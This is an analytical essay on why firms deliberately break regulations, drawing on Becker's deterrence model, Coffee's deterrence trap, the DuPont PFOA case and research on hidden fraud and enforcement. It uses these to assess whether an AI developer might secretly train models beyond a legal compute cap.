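# Why firms deliberately break regulations, and when an AI developer might train in secret

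## What a deliberate violation by a firm is, and what covert training would be

Corporate crime is conduct by a firm, or by employees acting for it, that the law forbids and punishes. The term covers price-fixing, bribery, illegal pollution and false tax returns, as well as minor offenses such as failing to send a report to the regulator. The sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the subject in a 1939 address to the American Sociological Association. Criminologists, economists and organization scholars have since offered several explanations of why firms break rules they know apply to them.

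Some researchers and legislators want governments to forbid training AI models beyond a set limit. A developer under such a law could obey it, fight it in court, or keep training in secret. Nobody has yet observed a developer making that choice, so any forecast has to rely on how firms in other industries have behaved, and the comparison works only if the terms mean the same thing in both cases.

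### Crime for the firm and crime against it

A common definition of corporate crime is conduct by a corporation, or by employees acting on its behalf, that is "proscribed and punishable by law". It comes from a 1984 book on the drug industry by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on how law restrains firms, adopts it. The definition covers civil and administrative offences as well as criminal ones, so it includes a company's failure to file a required report.

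The definition also does not require a conviction. Grünenthal, the German company that sold the sedative thalidomide, went on trial after the drug had caused severe birth defects. According to Multinational Monitor (1984), doctors running clinical trials had told the company about side effects such as giddiness and nausea before the launch, but it put the drug on sale over the counter anyway. After more than two years, the court dropped the charges with the prosecution's agreement. Grünenthal agreed to pay $31 million to the German thalidomide children, and the court made no finding of guilt or innocence. Braithwaite rejected the conclusion that the marketing was therefore not a crime. This seems the right choice for research on motives, because a settlement does not change what managers knew, but it means researchers have to decide for themselves whether the company was guilty.

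The criminologist Steven Box distinguished crime for the corporation from crime against it, a distinction discussed in *You Can't Afford a Conscience in Business* (1993). Embezzling from an employer is crime against the corporation, so it is not corporate crime. Simpson and colleagues describe a corporate crime at Tyco, an American conglomerate, where the head of the tax department directed back-dated transactions so that the company could avoid reporting a capital gain of $170 million. The company stood to gain from this, but the manager did not, at least not directly.

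In practice, the distinction between offences committed for the firm and those committed for personal gain is not always clear. A manager whose scheme raises the firm's profit may get a bonus or promotion for it, and top managers sometimes use the firm's resources to enrich themselves, which the criminologists Kitty Calavita and Henry Pontell call "collective embezzlement". Simpson and colleagues classify such cases by motive and exclude offences whose purpose is largely personal.

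### From honest error to concealment

Braithwaite's definition leaves open what the people involved knew. Take a chemical plant whose permit limits how much solvent it may release into a river each day. The plant can exceed the limit in at least five ways:

- *Honest error.* A well-maintained meter develops a fault and shows too low a figure. The staff believe they are within the limit.
- *Neglect.* Nobody has serviced the meter for two years, in spite of reminders. The staff do not know about the excess because they have not looked.
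- *Contested reading.* The permit limits "process water". The company's lawyers sincerely hold that rainwater from the yard does not count, and the regulator holds that it does.
- *Open breach.* The manager goes over the limit, logs the true figures and pays the fine, or tells the regulator that the limit is unlawful and that a court should decide.
- *Concealed breach.* The manager goes over the limit and writes a lower figure in the log.

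Whether a violation is deliberate does not depend on how much harm it causes. An honest error can poison a town, and a manager can falsify a log to hide a discharge of a few litres.

A deliberate violation is a breach, open or concealed, by people who know or strongly suspect that the rule forbids what they do for the firm. Because strong suspicion is enough, the definition covers some conduct that looks milder from outside. It includes executives who commission a favourable legal opinion while privately expecting to lose in court, though they may appear to be relying in good faith on a contested reading of the rule. It also includes a manager who avoids checking a meter for fear of what it would show, though this may look like neglect.

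Covert training means training an AI model beyond a legal limit while concealing it from the regulator. A developer that exceeds the limit because it miscounted has concealed nothing, but the mistake can become covert training if someone discovers it and the managers decide to keep quiet and carry on. A developer that announces a forbidden training run breaks the law deliberately but not covertly, and the regulator can respond the same day. Companies also routinely keep their training plans from rivals, which is not covert training if they hide nothing from the authorities.

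This narrows the relevant evidence. A firm that often files its reports late is careless or thinks little of the rule, but that doesn't show it would lie to an inspector.

### Who decides when "the firm" decides

When a firm decides to cheat, particular people make that decision, and their rank can vary widely. The board and the chief executive may approve a breach. The head of a business unit may order one and assure the board that all is well. Or a few specialists may do it and tell nobody above them. The Tyco case, as Simpson and colleagues describe it, is of the second kind. The head of one department gave the directions, and the company as a whole benefited.

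People in a firm can therefore benefit from a violation without knowing about it. If the head of a research division exceeded a training limit to meet a deadline, the shareholders, directors and sales staff would all gain from the better model, though none of them might know how it was produced. Directors may be ignorant because someone deceived them, or because they set a demanding target and deliberately did not ask how the division met it. These two cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, when all the directors have a reason to say they were deceived.

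The level also affects which explanation is plausible. A board can weigh a fine against the whole company's profit, while a unit head is more likely to worry about how missing a target would affect their career. The size of an AI training run probably matters too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Whoever allocates a company's chips would presumably have to approve a run far above a limit, so a few researchers acting alone are unlikely to be responsible for a large breach, though they could more plausibly be responsible for a small one.

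### Training compute, thresholds and caps

Most proposed limits rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Among 2025 models, Scher and colleagues put China's DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

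Laws already in force use such numbers as thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, according to Introl's *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*. A developer above the threshold takes on extra duties, which in California include releasing a transparency report when a model launches and, for the largest companies, publishing and following a framework for handling catastrophic risks. A developer that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and meets its duties has broken neither law.

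Other American states have passed similar laws. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed one that mirrors California's, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers there agreed to replace the compute-based test with one of $500 million in revenue (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

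A training cap is a different kind of rule because it forbids the training itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of one. Scher and colleagues propose a more detailed agreement that would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, and a run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would exceed it by a factor of four. They chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute each year. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

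No binding cap on AI training appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that the bill did not yet have a number, and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass. President Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the government to back a ban on superintelligence, which the government called the wrong approach, as Stan's *70 UK lawmakers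 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports.

In 2026, American officials have intervened in the release of AI models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request and opened it to the public after the administration agreed. The company had already trained the model by then.

Proposals have moved away from a simple FLOP figure. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation that would let the government block internal training runs as well as releases. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei now prefers limits tied to what a model can do over limits on compute. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees and favours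 caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) work out a version that would let companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute for research that makes models more capable.

The choice between these designs affects how easily a developer could break the rule by accident. Engineers can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, so a developer that goes far beyond a FLOP cap almost certainly knows it. A cap on the share of compute depends on how a company classifies its projects, and plenty of research serves both safety and capability. A limit on capabilities is even easier to break by accident, since a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, and lawyers could argue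 for years about which models have them. Honest errors and disputes over interpretation would be common under such a rule, and a developer could pass off a deliberate violation as one of them.

No cap is in force, so covert training remains hypothetical. A developer that hid a very large run from European regulators today might breach its duty to report, but the run itself would be lawful.

### What researchers can see

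The evidence therefore has to come from other industries, and it has a serious flaw because researchers mostly see the firms that were caught. Simpson and colleagues found no national database of corporate offences in the United States, and no equivalent of the victim surveys that show how much street crime goes unreported to the police. Most studies are retrospective case studies, often of sensational scandals.

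Suppose 100 firms conceal a breach. At 20 of them, many employees know about it, and regulators catch half. At the other 80, only a few know, and regulators catch one in twenty. The case files then contain ten breaches that many employees knew about and four that few did. A researcher who relies on these files will conclude that about 70 percent of concealed breaches are known to many employees, when the true figure is 20 percent. The distortion is worst for the conduct at issue here, because good concealment keeps cases out of the files.

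Case histories also lack a comparison group. Even if every convicted firm had punishing sales targets, this would prove little until someone counted the law-abiding firms with the same targets. Some researchers avoid both problems by describing a hypothetical situation to managers and asking what they would do. This method doesn't depend on offenders being caught, but the answers are only stated intentions, and a manager filling in a questionnaire risks nothing. A few economists have tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, which helps more with measuring hidden offences than with explaining them.

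Pooling many studies does not solve this problem, partly because they do not all measure the same thing. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, revisited data from a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many results) of corporate crime deterrence and concluded that the method was a poor fit. Studies that seem to differ only in technique may cover different conduct, and researchers have never agreed on what outcome they are studying. An average across missing paperwork and price-fixing may describe neither. The closest evidence for covert training is therefore a small set of well-documented concealed breaches. Court records and internal emails from such cases can show what the pressure was and who knew, but not how many firms under the same pressure obeyed the law, or broke it and got away with it.

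## Breaking the law as a calculation of gain and penalty

Economists argue that firms deliberately break rules because they expect to gain more than they will lose. Scholars of regulation call a firm that decides this way an amoral calculator. Such a firm does not consider itself obliged to obey, but it would comply if compliance became more profitable.

The standard version of this explanation comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. Becker wrote mainly about individuals but meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime too, and others have since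 applied it to firms.

### The basic rule

For a firm, the calculation has three parts:

- *The gain (G)* is what the firm gets from the violation beyond what it would have earned lawfully. Costs that it avoids count as gain.
- *The probability of punishment (p)* is the chance that the authorities both discover the violation and succeed in punishing it. If they discover it but cannot prove it, the firm pays nothing.
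- *The penalty (F)* is what the punishment costs the offender, in money. Becker converts prison terms into money as well, by adding up the lost earnings and the value that the prisoner puts on freedom.

The expected penalty is p × F, and the firm violates the rule when G is greater than p × F.

Suppose the chemical plant can stay within its limit on solvent releases by building a treatment unit for $10 million, or secretly exceed the limit and save the money. If the regulator has a 25 percent chance of catching the firm and fining it $60 million, the expected penalty is $15 million, so the firm builds the unit. If the chance were only 10 percent, the expected penalty would be $6 million and the firm would exceed the limit. The managers act on their own estimate of the chance, which may be far from the true one.

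This rule assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome. A 25 percent chance of a $60 million fine and a 50 percent chance of a $30 million fine both average $15 million, but people who dislike risk will fear the larger fine more, and people who enjoy risk will fear the likelier one more. Becker noted that experienced judges tend to think a higher chance of punishment deters better than a harsher punishment. He reasoned that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk.

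Catching offenders takes police, inspectors and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. The rule therefore also suggests that a government could save money by catching very few offenders and fining those few enormously. Becker derived this result himself, and it assumes that offenders are indifferent to risk and able to pay.

### Delay and lost reputation

Courts often punish firms years after the violation, and a delayed fine is a smaller burden because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 8 percent, $60 million due in ten years is worth about $28 million today. The delay reduces the chemical firm's expected penalty from $15 million to $6.9 million, so the firm now does better by polluting.

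The risk of losing reputation, by contrast, discourages violations. Suppose discovery would also cost the firm $40 million in lost business, again ten years from now. The total loss would then be $100 million, worth about $46 million today. A quarter of that is $11.6 million, which is enough to make the firm build the treatment unit.

The size of this loss depends a good deal on who the victims are. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses an estimate that a company loses 25 percent of its equity value when a fraud comes to light, almost all of it through lost reputation. But *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites research in which firms that harmed outsiders, for example by polluting, suffered no significant loss of reputation. A likely reason is that a fraudulent firm's investors and customers fear that it will cheat them next,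 whereas most of a polluting firm's customers do not live near its factory.

### When the firm cannot pay

A firm can't lose more than it has. If the chemical firm will be worth only $50 million in ten years, the fine and the lost business together can cost its owners no more than that. The expected loss in today's money is then $5.8 million, which makes polluting profitable again.

The law professor John Coffee called this limit the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). He imagined a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8 percent risk of getting caught. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which is more than the company has.

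The same thing can happen to much larger firms. Suppose a firm stands to gain $1 billion from a breach and has a 5 percent chance of punishment. The fine would have to be $20 billion for the expected penalty to match the gain. If the whole firm is worth $10 billion, its owners lose the same amount whether the court imposes $10 billion or $20 billion, so the expected penalty can't exceed $500 million, half the gain. Raising the maximum fine in the statute would not deter the firm. The government would have to raise the chance of punishment above 10 percent, or threaten something other than the firm's money. In general, fines alone can deter a firm only if the probability of punishment is higher than the gain divided by the firm's worth.

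Coffee doubted that letting a firm borrow to pay a fine, or pay it in instalments, helps much. Banks are reluctant to lend to a newly convicted company that may face further lawsuits, and instalments without high interest amount to a smaller fine. He also pointed out that judges are unwilling to impose the largest fines because these fall on people who had no part in the crime.

The legal economist Steven Shavell studied the same limit in accident law, where a defendant who cannot pay for the full harm is called "judgment-proof". Such a defendant has too little reason to take care, because they will not have to pay for all of the damage. This applies to accidents as much as to crimes. A firm may also be able to make itself unable to pay, for instance by moving a dangerous business into a separate company with few assets.

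How often firms are in the trap depends on how often they get caught. Coffee argued that most corporate crimes are easy to conceal, because the victims of a toxic product or a rigged price may never learn that anyone harmed them. He made a partial exception for price-fixing, because dozens of firms and many employees may share the secret, and the conspirators have to buy off or drive out any new competitor. A safety or environmental violation may be known only within a single firm. When Coffee wrote, nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of detection for any of these crimes, so his figures are illustrations.

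### Managers who calculate for themselves

A manager decides whether the firm breaks a rule, and the manager's gains and losses differ from the firm's. The analysis so far has left out this difference by treating the firm as one person.

Suppose the chemical firm again has ample money, and polluting would gain it $10 million but lose it $11.6 million on average, so its shareholders would want it to obey. The plant manager, however, gets a $200,000 bonus this year for staying within budget, which the treatment unit would make impossible. If the violation comes to light in ten years, the manager would lose $1 million in pay and prospects, but only if they still work in the industry, which has a 50% chance. The manager's expected loss is therefore $125,000, or about $58,000 in today's money. Because this is less than the bonus, the manager pollutes, against the firm's interest.

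Coffee gave a harsher version, in which managers may lose their jobs if they obey the law. A company would probably avoid a crime that carries a 40 percent risk of discovery. But a middle manager who faces a 50 percent chance of being fired for missing a profit quota may still find the crime attractive, especially since the company's conviction would hurt that manager only indirectly.

Many economists have replied that a firm with enough to lose would police its own staff. Coffee answered that managers can hide misconduct from their superiors as well as from the state, and that a firm in the deterrence trap has little reason to look for it. The second point seems more important for very profitable violations, because that is when the firm has the least incentive to supervise.

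Managers may also obey the law even when breaking it would benefit the firm as a whole, because they could lose their freedom and social standing if convicted, and perhaps no bonus is worth that. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Coffee (1980) called fines an inefficient way to deter crime by organizations and urged a focus on the individual decision-maker. By 1981 he wanted prosecutors to pursue both the individual and the firm.

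Coffee also doubted that managers calculate as carefully as the model requires. They do not know the odds of getting caught, so their decisions depend heavily on their attitude to risk. In role-playing experiments, business people made riskier choices in small groups than they did alone. Coffee thought one plausible explanation was that groups are more optimistic and so underestimate the danger. Overworked managers may also take the first solution that looks good enough, and falsifying a record is often the quickest. Becker's approach, as he pointed out, does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. But if managers misjudge the odds of getting caught, an outsider who knows the true odds cannot predict what they will do.

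### DuPont and C8

Testing the model on a real decision requires records of what the managers believed about gain, penalty and risk when they made it. Such records rarely leave a company, but lawsuits over pollution by DuPont, the American chemical company, made thousands of its internal documents public.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. Its West Virginia plant released the chemical into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. Shapira and Zingales conclude from the documents that the company knew by the early 1980s that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled the chemical during pregnancy, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water around the plant and found PFOA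 in it.

In May of that year, the heads of nine business units met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and other legal and scientific staff. The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste in an incinerator, or keep using it and do nothing about the emissions. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to keep using PFOA without the incinerator, and the company then more than doubled production. People near the top of the company made this decision, whereas Coffee had thought that the worst environmental violations came almost entirely from lower managers.

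Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984. For the profits and the cost of the incinerator they used figures from the memo of the meeting. They had no record of the penalty that the executives expected, though insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they assumed that the executives foresaw exactly what DuPont would later pay. That came to roughly $1.1 billion up to 2017, including $670 million in that year to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. They then converted everything into 1984 values:

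| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from using PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | about $19 million |
| Legal sanctions that DuPont paid up to 2017 | about $100 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | at least $369 million |

The sanctions had a low value because they came late. DuPont made the largest payment 33 years after the meeting, and the interest rate on safe investments in 1984 was 9.8 percent, so each dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984.

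The incinerator was clearly the best choice for society, at a cost of $19 million compared with at least $369 million of harm. Whether it was worthwhile for shareholders depended on the probability of punishment, because spending $19 million to avoid $100 million in sanctions pays only if that probability is above 19 percent. Stopping altogether would not have paid even if punishment had been certain, since the profits were about eleven times the sanctions.

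Shapira and Zingales cannot say whether the executives thought the chance was below 19 percent, but they find it hard to imagine that the executives put it higher. One piece of evidence is a 1991 amnesty in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let companies report chemical risks late without full penalties. The agency received 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. If all of these reports were overdue, companies had been making only about one in five of the required reports on time.

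Shapira and Zingales also list four unlikely events that led to DuPont's punishment. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a case against DuPont. DuPont's staff wrote unguarded emails, not realizing that the plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a large health study that linked PFOA to six diseases. If the four events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

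This last argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any event seems improbable if one multiplies together the probabilities of the steps that led to it. The relevant probability is that of DuPont being punished by any route, including a whistleblower or a different lawsuit, and it must be higher than the probability of this particular route. The amnesty is better evidence, but it shows how seldom companies reported risks, not how often the authorities punished those that kept silent.

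The other estimates are fairly robust. The sanctions counted here end in 2017, but a further $1 billion paid in 2024 would have added only about $24 million in 1984 values, and the break-even probability would still be about 15 percent. The interest rate affects the result more. At 5 percent, the payments up to 2017 would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and an incinerator would have been much easier to justify. A company facing the same decision when interest rates are low therefore has more reason to fear lawsuits far in the future.

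The executives also didn't have much to fear for themselves. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not connect the others with the scandal. Many of them had also held share options or bonuses tied to earnings, which aligned their interests with those of the shareholders, so we can't tell from this case whether they were serving themselves or the shareholders.

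It is also uncertain whether the executives made any such calculation. The memo of the meeting records a consensus that C8 posed no health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, though it left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. Their numbers show that polluting was probably a good bet for shareholders, but not that the executives polluted because they had worked this out.

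The case is also limited as evidence about lawbreaking, because American law at the time presumed chemicals already in use, such as PFOA, to be safe. Much of what DuPont decided in 1984 was therefore to risk lawsuits rather than break a ban. Its concealment comes closest to a deliberate violation, because companies did have to tell the EPA about substantial risks. In 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle a case over its failure to disclose information.

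Through that concealment, DuPont also tried to lower its chance of being punished, which the basic model assumes a firm can't change. A company lawyer taught employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, and in 1991 executives refused to fund a health study, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". A higher fine makes such efforts more worthwhile, so it can lead a firm to hide more instead of polluting less. Shapira and Zingales therefore put more weight on getting information out of companies, for example by rewarding whistleblowers, than on larger sanctions.

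### How much fraud stays hidden

An amnesty reveals only the violations that companies choose to report. Dyck and colleagues found a better way to measure the hidden ones, at least for financial fraud by large listed US companies.

They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited about one fifth of these companies. When the fraud at its client Enron came to light in late 2001, suspicion fell on Andersen's other clients. These clients had to find new auditors, who did not want to inherit a scandal, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) went looking for the next Enron. Other companies faced much less scrutiny. The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies.

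The estimate rests on the assumptions that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. Suppose that nine in every hundred companies in each group were committing fraud. Scrutiny exposes all nine among the Andersen clients, while the usual methods expose three among the others. An observer who sees only the exposed frauds can divide three by nine and conclude that the usual methods catch a third.

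The best estimate is that 33 percent of frauds come to light in normal times (95 percent confidence interval: 24 to 45 percent). In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud each year (interval: 7 to 14 percent).

The more worrying assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, because if they were, the method would exaggerate the hidden share of fraud. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. The former Andersen clients also did not differ significantly from other companies in frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. If the other assumption is wrong and some fraud escaped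 even that scrutiny, the estimate is too low and more than two thirds of fraud stays hidden.

One of the estimate's two components, frauds that auditors exposed, consists of only 21 cases. Excluding communication and transport companies raised the detection rate on this measure from 29 to 59 percent, which no longer differed significantly from full detection. The other component, corrections of published accounts, includes 168 cases, and its detection rate barely changed with the same exclusion. But a company may correct its accounts without having committed fraud.

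The 10 percent figure applies a detection rate from accounting cases to a broader class of securities fraud. Using the 47 percent rate that the researchers measured for that broader class, the share of companies committing fraud would be about 7 percent. The cases are also allegations that companies settled, so no court established intent to deceive, and some may not have been deliberate violations. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), a draft from nine years earlier, estimated that one quarter of fraud was detected and that one company in seven committed it. Most such fraud seems to have stayed hidden, but the exact share of companies committing it remains uncertain.

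If the chance of punishment is about one in three, a fine of only about three times the gain is enough to deter, and many large companies could pay that. The deterrence trap would then be unusual for this kind of fraud. But auditors, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers all have reasons to look for false accounts, whereas in 1984 nobody outside DuPont was testing the tap water near its plant for PFOA. There is no good reason to think the chance of discovering that kind of breach was anywhere near one in three.

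## Whether punishment and inspection deter firms

If firms weigh gains against penalties, they should break fewer rules when regulators inspect more often, punish more reliably or impose larger fines. Researchers have tested this prediction by comparing enforcement records with violation records, and by asking managers what they expect and what they would do. The records support the prediction better than the managers' answers do.

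### Two reviews of the research

In their 2014 review, Simpson and colleagues looked for every quantitative study in English of whether the law restrains corporate crime, and found 265 that qualified. The studies covered laws, punishments such as fines and prison, warning letters, and what the reviewers call regulatory policy, mostly inspections and the staff and money for them. Some studies combined several of these. The reviewers kept apart studies of individuals, companies and regions, and separated one-time comparisons from studies that followed changes over time. This gave them 40 categories, but only 19 had enough data to calculate an average effect.

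Some categories had two averages because the studies measured effects in different ways, so there were 25 averages in all. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. None of the averages for punishment was significant.

Most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies and were very imprecise, so they do not show that punishment fails. In five studies that compared groups of companies, punishment reduced offending by an average of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ from one another). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from an increase of 1.1 to a reduction of 1.5, so punishment could greatly increase or greatly reduce offending.

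More worryingly, weaker studies tended to find stronger deterrence, so some of the apparent deterrence may come from poor methods. Non-experimental studies found more deterrence than experiments in both categories where the reviewers could compare them. Older studies, which the reviewers suspected were less rigorous, found more than recent ones in seven of eight categories.

Two years later, most of the same researchers published a more hopeful analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures significantly affected both individuals and companies.

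The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since the 2014 results already contained these findings. In eight studies that compared groups of companies, those under stricter regulatory policy offended less, by a highly significant 0.87 standard deviations. In eighteen others that calculated correlations, stricter policy was associated on average with slightly more offending, but the result was not significant. The 2014 summary described the effects on companies as contradictory and never significant, which does not match the figures in the body of the review. The later article put the positive results first. 3ie, an organization that assesses research on public programmes, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which is a reason to prefer the first, more cautious review.

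The finding about combined measures is also weaker than it sounds. The 2014 review's coding rules include in this category studies that merged several things into one score, such as managers' ratings of how likely prosecution was and how likely an inspection was. A merged score may predict offending better because it measures the overall strictness of enforcement more accurately, even if the combination itself adds nothing. The average correlation for companies in that review was 0.11, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending.

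Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) thought the 2016 conclusions were credible given the limits of the data, and singled out inspections as particularly important. But he disagreed with the call for a more consistent measure of corporate crime, because governments pass safety laws to prevent deaths and injuries, and researchers should count those too. Counting them can also reveal harm to workers at firms that look compliant because they have learned to hide their violations.

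Research on injuries does support enforcement. Scholz and Gray's *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990) covered 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Inspections reduced injuries at the inspected plants, and enforcement in general reduced injuries at other plants after a delay.

### How a fine for one mill affects the others

Regulators often inspect the firms they already suspect, which can make inspection look useless or even harmful. Suppose badly run plants each commit eight violations a year without an inspection and six with one, while well-run plants each commit two. If the regulator inspects only the badly run plants, the inspected plants will have six violations each and the others two. Inspection will appear to increase violations, even though it reduced them by a quarter at the inspected plants.

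The economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward tried to get around this problem in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of water pollution from 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. They used monthly reports that the mills had to file on their own discharges, so a violation could appear in the data even if nobody had inspected the mill. They examined how violations changed after fines and inspections, while allowing for regulators generally paying more attention to some mills than to others.

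An additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64 percent in the following year and about 27 percent the year after. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Managers don't know how likely a violation is to bring a fine, and when another mill has to pay one, they conclude that the regulator is more willing to punish than they had thought.

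This is probably the best evidence here for the calculating model, because the effect depends on what managers can infer about their own risk. It also means that studies of only the punished firm will miss most of the benefit of punishing it. Making a fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by only about 0.1 percent. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine did.

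In an average month, only a little over 2 percent of the mills were in violation, though almost half broke a limit at least once during the nine years of data. A 64 percent reduction would lower a monthly violation rate of 2 percent to about 0.7 percent.

A fine might also lead mills to falsify their reports instead of polluting less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported different rates of compliance when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference, even after recent fines. Employees could also go to prison for false reports, whereas the company paid the fines for pollution. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill's managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its discharges during the visit, and Shimshack and Ward concede that their test would miss this. Their results are strong evidence that fines deter violations that firms report, but weaker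 evidence about those they conceal.

It is less clear whether regulators should try to catch more offenders or punish them more harshly. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, cites field research in which the probability of punishment had a larger effect than its severity, and laboratory experiments in which severity had the larger effect. A fine can also be too small to matter. *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, a Corporate Crime Reporter interview about American nursing homes, quotes a warning that fines below half a percent of a home's annual patient revenue may not deter it, while very large ones could damage its finances.

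### What managers have in mind

Some famous cases do show managers calculating. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), recalls that executives who fixed the price of heavy electrical equipment admitted they knew it was illegal. In its documents, the carmaker Ford compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost in accidents without the redesign.

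Such cases may be exceptions. The Australian criminologist Peter Grabosky studied 17 cases of misconduct by public agencies, including excessive force by police and prison officers and gross waste of public money. According to Vaughan, he found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. People often use force in anger, and an agency does not profit from wasting money, so one would expect less calculation in these cases than when a company saves millions by polluting.

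Sally Simpson, the lead author of the 2014 review, interviewed managers for *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* and found that they generally did not think about legal sanctions when they made ethical choices at work. When they did, they thought of offences such as embezzlement, bribery and employee theft. They seem to have associated punishment much more with what people ordinarily call crime than with offences a firm commits for its own benefit.

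Interviews of this kind do not show whether managers who expect more punishment obey more. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), tested this on 410 chief executives of Australian nursing homes. They chose nursing homes because the expected utility model should work well there. An average home had about forty employees and no middle managers, so the person who answered the questions usually also controlled the organization.

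The government had introduced 31 standards for nursing homes, on matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety. Braithwaite and Makkai asked each executive how likely the authorities were to discover serious violations, how likely each of five sanctions would then be, and how bad each sanction would be for the home. The executives rated severity on a scale where losing federal funding for new residents counted as 1.

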